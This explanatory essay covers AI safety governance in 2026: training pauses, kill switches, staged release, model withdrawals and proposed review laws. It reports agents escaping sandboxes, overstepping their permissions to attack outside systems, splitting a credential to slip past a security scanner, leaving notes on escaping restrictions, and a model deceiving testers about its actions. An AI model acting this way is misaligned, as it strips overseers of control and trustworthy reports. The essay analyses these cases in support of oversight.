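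The August slowdown was broader. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The pause covered its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through repeated attempts and rewards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. The incident was a warning, but the evidence about Astra came from a review, so the slowdown can't be credited to the warning alone.

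OpenAI reacted faster on 20 September, when its monitor caught a model that had gained limited internet access during training. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The halt must therefore have begun within about a day of the event. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to different behaviour, so this event may not have been the only reason.

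A week into the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This moved part of the review from release to training, where most of the incidents had occurred.

OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to justify continuing the test, instead of having to justify stopping it.

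In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, and that if Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring program decides to intervene. OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system or how many of those interventions were false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether staff will keep taking the alerts seriously.

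On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, outside assessors that study how AI models behave. METR will examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

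The warnings slowed Anthropic and OpenAI and changed how they work, but didn't stop the release of more capable models. Anthropic tightened its own rules, paused some tests that gave models internet access and delayed part of its next model's training. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use.

Governments responded mostly by investigating what had already happened. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, other states asked it to preserve documents, and California filed its lawsuit in November. These actions may make developers more careful, but a court case can take years, and OpenAI's next major training run was only weeks away.

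### Whether developers could have acted sooner

OpenAI could have justified some of these steps before anyone was hurt. It was testing how well its models could break into computers, with safeguards reduced so that it could see their full ability. It was obvious that a capable model in such a test might attack the computers around it, and by 26 May staff had seen agents get past the restrictions. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of its coding agents, so it could have extended this monitoring to research without inventing a new method. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

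Stopping the test on 27 June would also have cost little compared with what followed. Suppose stopping would have cost OpenAI $1 million in delays and would certainly have prevented a break-in that cost everyone involved a total of $50 million. On these invented figures, stopping was worthwhile if the chance of such a break-in was above 2 per cent. Responders who had just found agents moving through the network without permission could reasonably have thought the chance was higher.

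The decision of 27 June looks easier in hindsight than it was. If responders see hundreds of odd alerts and nearly all are harmless, stopping for each one will disrupt a lot of research. The responders also had no earlier case in which agents had worked together to attack another company. Both points help to explain the decision, but they are weaker excuses for restarting the tests two days after finding that agents had taken administrator-level control of a system.

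The longer pauses were harder to justify in advance. Halting the training of every leading model for 11 days is expensive, and in May OpenAI had seen only a few cases of agents going beyond their permissions. By September the cases included an attack on another company, a breach of a government health service and a new failure of the controls OpenAI had just strengthened. A manager could have rejected an 11-day halt in May and ordered one in September without being inconsistent.

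Earlier incidents could have provided that evidence if anyone had noticed them at the time. The Medicare breach came 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's first breach was in April. If the companies had found these incidents at once and told each other, OpenAI would have known in June that agents under test were getting into real systems. Instead, the industry learned of them after the attack on Hugging Face, the most conspicuous incident.

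### Whether small incidents will be enough

Some people called the July attack a "warning shot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). A warning shot is an event small enough to recover from but alarming enough to make people act. One of the main disagreements about AI safety is whether society can rely on getting one.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman recommended releasing increasingly powerful systems gradually, so that people and institutions have time to adapt and developers can learn from experience. On this view, small failures help make the process safe.

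In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer and colleagues (2026) make a related but more cautious case for governments. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules, and warn that California must make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. Their approach depends on useful evidence appearing before the worst harm occurs.

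The events of 2026 partly support this view. An attack that killed nobody led OpenAI to interrupt valuable work, extend its monitoring and let outsiders in. Its next known failure was smaller, and the company responded in about a day instead of weeks. But OpenAI had again failed to keep a model off the internet, two months after it started rebuilding its defences against that kind of failure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will settle the matter. He discusses an experiment in which smoke entered a room where people were filling in forms. Most people who were alone reported it, but only 10 per cent did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and that nothing will do the same for advanced AI. OpenAI staff behaved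 similarly to the people in the experiment in June, when they saw the danger signs and carried on. But the July attack did make it acceptable for a leading company to stop training, which is more agreement than one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

A harder objection is that minor incidents may not precede the gravest dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with harmful aims could behave well while it was weak, because misbehaving would get it corrected, and turn on people only when they could no longer stop it. A record with few incidents would then be falsely reassuring. Fixing the visible failures could make things worse if developers unintentionally taught models to hide their behaviour. The agents in the 2026 incidents did not behave like this. They left plenty of evidence, and OpenAI attributes their actions to attempts to complete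 their tests. But they did obtain credentials for a monitoring tool, so developers can't assume that models will be unable to access the systems that provide the warnings.

Misuse in biology could be similar. Someone who used a model to help make a dangerous virus might give no public sign before people fell ill. The developer might get some earlier warning from suspicious requests, but only if it ran the model on its own computers and recognised what the person was doing.

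Speed is a problem even for dangers that appear in a small form first. Dubach, a blogger who went through Hugging Face's records, counts 17,613 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, or more than two a minute on average. At that rate, agents would take about 70 more actions during the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows staff to rule out a false alarm, and one or two during the 35 seconds that Control Room needs. Those delays might be acceptable for an attack like this one. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to trace it to its own agents, and California's deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days. If a future attack did most of its damage in an afternoon, only an automatic response or a review beforehand could limit the damage.

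Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on 22 November for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers have reliable ways to control them, though he did not commit the company to stopping. His call is some evidence that he does not expect small incidents to provide enough time.

The case for relying on warnings is therefore strongest for harms like the break-ins of 2026, which were visible, limited and partly reversible. It is much weaker for a model that conceals what it is doing, and the incidents companies have detected provide little evidence about that danger. Apollo's work at OpenAI addresses that danger more directly, because the team will assess whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI's monitors would catch it.

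## Staged release and the withdrawal of models

In a *staged release*, a developer combines review with warnings by opening access to a model in steps. The developer reviews the evidence before each step, then watches what happens and decides whether to continue, stop or go back. Each review can use evidence that the previous one lacked, and warnings come while fewer people are at risk. But the developer has to wait long enough at each step to learn something, and going back has to remain possible.

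OpenAI used the term "staged release" in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In a submission to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) says it didn't know whether criminals would use GPT-2 for things like phishing emails. It therefore published a family of models over time, and released the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. OpenAI couldn't withdraw a model once it was published, so it could only limit how much it released at each step. For GPT-3 in 2020, it chose hosted access instead, partly so that it could change who had access if harmful uses appeared.

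### What each stage adds

| Stage | New evidence | Who bears the risk | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | How the model pursues rewards, and whether its sandbox holds | The developer, and outsiders if the model gets out | Stopping the run, and perhaps returning to an earlier copy |
| Internal deployment | How the model handles long, practical tasks | Staff, company systems and anyone those systems can reach | Switching off staff access |
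| Limited partners | How the model works in other organisations | The partners and their customers | Ending access for a known list of users |
| General release | Attempts at misuse, unexpected uses and rarer faults | Users and anyone they harm | Withdrawing a model that people may depend on |
| Published weights | What people do with copies they can alter | Potentially everyone | Recalling every copy, which nobody can do |

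In its November account of its three stages, OpenAI explains why each needs a separate safety review. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. Clearing a model for work in a sandbox therefore doesn't show that staff can safely let it use their Slack messages.

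Internal deployment had already exposed a fault of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. Staff told it to improve a method for training small language models and to post the results only to Slack. Participants in the public benchmark it was working on were instructed to submit their results to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then submitted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

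In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the scanner never checked the credential whole.

OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had missed this behaviour. The company paused staff access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor, so it restored limited access. But the replay covered only a small set of situations that staff already knew about, so it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen.

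OpenAI also could not fully undo what the model had done. It quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries credit it, including one by a competitor's model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The method was harmless, but a stolen password or a working attack program would have been just as hard to take back.

### Harm before release

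Such cases support the argument that reviewing a model before release comes too late. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the Hugging Face attack to a new aeroplane that crashes during a test flight and hits people who were not passengers.

Researchers often work with internal versions of a model that lack the public version's safeguards, so a dishonest employee could use one for a cyberattack. Developers also use models to write code for later models. A model that subtly altered experimental results could mislead its developers for a long time, since they don't know in advance what the results should be. Transformer cites a Reuters report that one of OpenAI's internal models left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's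 restrictions. The notes are a worrying sign, though not a case of successful sabotage.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that by the time a company discovers that its new model is dangerous, the model already exists. Even if the company decides not to release it, somebody could steal it or release it by accident. The think tank gives the example of LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights became public unintentionally. It wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build, and to require safety guarantees before development.

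A review before training starts has less evidence, because there is no model to test. Reviewers would have to predict the model's abilities from its planned size and its predecessors, so a government might forbid a harmless model or permit a dangerous one. Reviewers can judge the developer's precautions much better, such as whether the computers can reach the internet, whether a monitor can stop the run and who will answer its alerts.

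In September, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing frontier reinforcement learning. The proposal is mostly about such precautions. In a safety case for training, the developer has to argue that it can contain a model whose abilities and behavior are still changing.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommended that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. It also recommended having partly trained versions of a model attack its sandbox, so that engineers can close the gaps before training continues.

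OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment.

Developers can divide training into stages by testing partly trained versions of a model. In August OpenAI continued smaller training runs while it paused its largest one, which it restarted on the 28th after introducing new security requirements. If a small run reveals unwanted behavior, engineers can correct it before they use far more computing power on the large one. They still have to guess whether a model that behaves well after a short run will do so after a longer one.

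OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from its new security standards, and estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running it. A competitor that skips both precautions can move faster. OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under its proposal of 30 November, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would be whether they can reliably monitor a model. Such a rule would keep a careful company from falling behind, but it would also slow the leading company's rivals.

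### Limited and cancelled launches

According to the news site Claw Times, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted rollout in spring 2026 instead of releasing it to the public, because the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for "critical cyber defenders" (Çelebi, 2026, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber*). Both companies wanted defenders to have such abilities before attackers did.

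OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers with safeguards against advanced cyber work, and gave a small group of testers fuller access. According to a September report in Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them. The company planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work.

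The two kinds of restriction can fail in different ways. Someone outside Anthropic's chosen group had to steal Mythos Preview or borrow an account to misuse it, whereas any Astra customer could try to use prompts to get past the model's refusals. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch the requests the model didn't refuse, and warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

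OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, but the model never reached customers. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tried to use external tools when that could create safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

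Cancelling the launch was easier than withdrawing the model later would have been, because no customer had started using it. The wait for a replacement was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on its own review, but weaker evidence of what a company would do if the delay looked likely to last a year, or if a rival were about to release something better.

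### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US government order to Anthropic in June 2026 tested whether a released model can be withdrawn. Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the order came from the Commerce Department.

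The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners to protect national security. Sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The order therefore applied to foreign residents, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening, saying this was necessary to comply. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A company without such controls may have to block all its users in order to exclude some of them.

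The letter didn't explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak that involved asking Fable to read particular code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before launch, testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

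Anthropic argued that the government's standard, if applied to every developer, would essentially stop all new frontier releases. This is a strong objection if Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is accurate, because the company suspects that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. But Anthropic was losing business, which gave it an obvious reason to describe the danger as small. The dispute is hard to settle without seeing the government's evidence.

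On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to supply the models to foreigners. The letter came 18 days after the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a vaguer condition than fixing a known jailbreak.

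The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people within hours. Restoring access took far longer, so a false alarm is disruptive even if the model eventually returns. The case is weaker evidence of how much disruption withdrawing an established model would cause. Fable and Mythos 5 were new, so customers had little time to build their work around them, and Anthropic's older models remained available.

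### The attempt to retire GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where people had used it for about 15 months. OpenAI considered GPT-5 better, but many users complained immediately. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

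This was the same model whose flattering update OpenAI had reversed in April 2025 without much resistance. People had used that update for only a few days, and reversing it gave them back a version they already knew. Switching models in August was also technically easy, because OpenAI controlled every computer involved, but users' attachment to the old model was an obstacle. Some of ChatGPT's users had grown dependent on a particular model in little more than a year, whereas the roads, power stations and suburbs in Collingridge's examples of entrenchment took decades to build.

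Withdrawing a dangerous model would probably be easier than this episode suggests. OpenAI was replacing a product, not responding to an emergency, so it could give in to users without admitting that it was putting anyone at risk. The loudest complaints may also have come from a small share of users. Even so, a developer that knows users will protest has a reason to wait for stronger evidence of harm before withdrawing a model, and people remain exposed while it waits.

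Developers can reduce the disruption of withdrawing a model by keeping a safe older one available and by warning customers that they may withdraw the new one. Business customers can prepare by checking that their software also works with another model. These steps are easier during a limited release, when the developer knows who the users are and can tell them not to rely on the model yet.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

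If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the June order could not have removed copies people had already downloaded. A developer can take down its download page, ask other sites to remove the model and publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old version can keep it and share it.

According to the Centre for Future Generations, retraining a copy of a model to remove its refusals may cost as little as $200, so a reviewer has to consider what the model could do without them.

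The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best models with published weights are about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, restricting a closed model gives defenders about four months before a comparable model can be downloaded. Suppose that partners with early access need two months to find and repair flaws in widely used software, and most organisations need another month to install the repairs. Four months would then be enough for most organisations, but a hospital that updates its equipment once a year would still be vulnerable when the downloadable model arrived.

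The lag between closed and published models is an average, so a published model may catch up sooner at some tasks and later at others. Limiting access to one company's model also does not stop another company from developing the same ability and releasing it more freely.

The table compares hosted and published models on three measures from earlier sections.

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
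|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Minutes to weeks, because the developer can examine requests but may miss or misread the signs | Often longer, because the developer usually has to hear about misuse from victims or researchers |
| Correction time | Seconds to hours after someone decides to act | No complete correction, because people can keep the old copies |
| Control cost | Low at first, then higher as users become dependent | Very high, because everyone else has to defend against the copies |

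A hosted model has the advantage on all three, but only if the developer uses that advantage. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the September incident, OpenAI's monitor flagged the model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run should have stopped automatically, and that when it didn't, staff were confused about whether to stop it.

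Detection also takes away some of users' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. People who run a published model themselves can keep their data private, study the model's inner workings and adapt it to their needs. No company or government can take the model away from them, which would have mattered to anyone relying on Fable on 12 June. These are good reasons to publish weights when a mistake would do limited damage, but they are much weaker when a model could help someone cause a disaster, because the rest of the world would have to live with the mistake.

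### What a small trial group can miss

For rare faults, gradual expansion is the best answer to the objection that a few hundred partners will never show what happens when millions of people use a model. Suppose a fault will seriously harm 1 user in 100,000 each month. A trial with 1,000 people has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a month. If the developer then expands to 10,000 users in the second month, 100,000 in the third and a million in the fourth, it should expect about ten cases in the fourth month, enough for someone to notice a pattern. By then, the fault will have harmed about 11 people in total. If the developer had started with 100 million users, it would have harmed about 1,000 in the first month.

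Gradual expansion protects people in this case even though the small trials found nothing. But it takes four months, about as long as Epoch's estimate of the lag for models with published weights, so a comparable model of that kind may be available before the developer of the hosted one finds the fault. The developer also has to count cases of harm and use the count to decide whether to expand, because expanding on fixed dates regardless would only delay the harm.

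Misuse is harder to study through a staged release because developers choose who gets early access. The organisations that tested Astra's cyber abilities were trusted to defend important systems, so a trial without incidents would be weak evidence of what criminals would do with the model.

Other effects depend on how many people around a user also have the model. One applicant who writes a job letter with AI may gain an advantage, but if every applicant does so, employers may stop reading letters. A trial with 1,000 people scattered across a country would miss this, whereas one that included most job seekers and employers in one town might reveal it. Developers could learn more about such effects by opening access to whole schools, firms or regions, although results from one place may not apply elsewhere.

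Even that kind of trial would miss slow effects, such as the changes in students' learning that Gans describes, if it lasted only a few months. To measure them, researchers would need some comparable schools to go without the model for years, and a developer can't arrange that once every pupil has it on their phone.

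## Whether governments can run reviews before release

Developers have made most frontier release decisions themselves. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic chose which partners could use Mythos Preview. The US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but customers already had them. No US statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model.

### What a working review needs

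A reviewer needs the legal power to refuse a release. The Office of Technology Assessment had no power to refuse anything, so Congress could praise its reports and still ignore them. A reviewer with that power can also set conditions, such as limiting a model's release to hospitals and power companies until they have repaired their software.

Reviewers also need more access than a customer has, because the safeguards on a public model hide what it can do. To judge a model's tendencies, they would want records of its training and of how the developer's staff have used it.

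How much time reviewers need depends on whether the tests already exist. GPT-6 Astra's median run against AISI's simulated network took less than two days, but AISI had spent five months building the network. The biology trial with novices ran for eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. In a month, reviewers can run tests they have already prepared, but they can't design new ones or measure how much a model helps people in a laboratory.

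Governments need money to hire specialists for these reviews. In the United States, the most likely reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A June 2026 draft bill would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* notes that the office has no funding without Congress's approval. The proposed $100 million a year would be about a tenth of what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends.

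The law also has to set a standard of proof and say who must meet it. When the evidence is inconclusive, a model stays off the market if the developer has to show that it is safe enough, but can be released if officials have to show that it is dangerous. Tests of frontier models leave so much doubt that this rule could decide more cases than the test results do.

Reviewers should not depend on the developer for their income, or on politicians who want to reward or punish that developer. Reviews also have to cover foreign models. A government can block a foreign company's hosted service or fine a company that sells in its market, but it can't stop a developer abroad from publishing a model's weights.

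### What governments require now

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government test how well their models can hack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials completed the testing framework by its deadline. If a model scores above a classified threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access to it before "trusted partners" receive it, and the developer can decline.

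The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu criticises this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) because no outside expert can catch a mistake. The government also hasn't published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, including one run by MITRE, check the evaluations, since they don't depend on developers for funding. This would take extra time, but the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

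Some of the secrecy is sensible. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and criminals could study them. Liu's assessors could work on classified premises, so an outside check wouldn't require publishing the tests.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the law's threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the market.

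Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer that has met its duties doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

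American states mostly require disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a summary of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer.

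The Illinois audits check compliance, so a developer could pass by following a lax safety plan. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while letting officials verify the companies' claims. It adds that the state will need to improve its capacity for evaluation.

China comes closest to requiring approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The national regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so a government can review hundreds of services before release.

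But the Chinese review tests for different things than AISI's does. Under the technical standard, companies should try at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and privacy. A 90 per cent pass rate may be reasonable for offensive remarks but would be useless for instructions on making a virus. The rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China, so they don't cover internal deployment.

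### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. It grew out of the broader June draft that included the $300 million for CAISI. The Institute for Law & AI called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without stronger federal powers and more room for state laws.

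Under the July bill, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time it releases the model. Larger companies would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor licensed by the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes this assessment as ongoing, so the verifier's role would be closer to continuous inspection than to approval before release.

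The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its *catastrophic risk*. The bill uses the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53: a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model escaping control.

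If a model is worth $30 billion to its users and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. Verifiers currently have no test that can determine which probability is right. Someone who gains nothing from the model might also object to bearing even a 1 per cent risk for the benefit of others.

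A verifier who finds an *imminent* catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and then go to court. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

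These limits would have prevented some of the confusion in June, when Anthropic received a letter that didn't explain the danger in detail. But 45 days is shorter than the biology trial, so the Secretary would have to rely on existing evidence or make a final finding before better evidence arrived.

Much also depends on the meaning of "imminent". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, rather than a present or impending disaster. A Secretary could argue that the risk exists as soon as criminals can use a model, even if an attack would take them a year to prepare. A judge might read the word more narrowly and expect signs that somebody was preparing an attack.

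Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This should discourage verifiers from approving models to please their clients. It could also lead them to report every conceivable weakness, leaving officials to work out which ones matter.

A company that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would be exempt from the safety plan, audit and verifier requirements, because only companies with more than $50 million in revenue count as large. Such a company might keep its best models for internal research, where most of the incidents of 2026 began. The new official in charge could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

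### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic showed lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill. The draft uses the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers would have to test their models, publish their findings and submit to periodic evaluation by independent organisations registered with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

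An evaluator who found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. To suspend the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other part of the government could suspend a model.

Requiring officials to go to a judge protects developers from hasty or political orders, and Anthropic had recently received an abrupt one. But officials must then use technical evidence to persuade a generalist judge while the model may already be in use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

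The draft is also weaker than Anthropic's public position. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside tests covering cyber abilities, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He compared them to the inspections that aircraft must pass before entering service. Inspectors can ground an unproven aircraft without showing that it is about to crash.

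The table judges the main schemes by the conditions above, using the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Scheme | Required before release | Power to refuse | Access and time | Reviewer | Standard | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; testing is voluntary | None | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Security agencies, with no outside check | Classified cyber benchmark | Only if the developer takes part |
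| EU AI Act | Testing and documents | No approval step, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The Commission can demand access; no fixed review period | Developer, then the AI Office | Legal duties, with risk limits the developer largely sets | Covered if sold in the EU |
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure | None | State officials receive reports, not the model | Developer | Developer's own plan | Hard to enforce abroad |
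| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Disclosure | None | Much as in California | Developer | Developer's own plan | Hard to enforce abroad |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Disclosure; yearly audit from 2028 | None | Auditors check compliance | Developer and outside auditor | Developer's own plan | Hard to enforce abroad |
| China's rules | Assessment and registration, in effect approval | Yes | The regulator can examine the service | Developer, then the state | Published pass rates, largely for content | Covered if offered to the public in China |
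| FRONTIER Act, not law | Disclosure, with continuing outside assessment of the largest developers | Emergency order only | Verifiers can see full records at any time | Licensed private verifier | Benefits outweigh risk; the Secretary must justify an order | Covered if the developer does business in the US |
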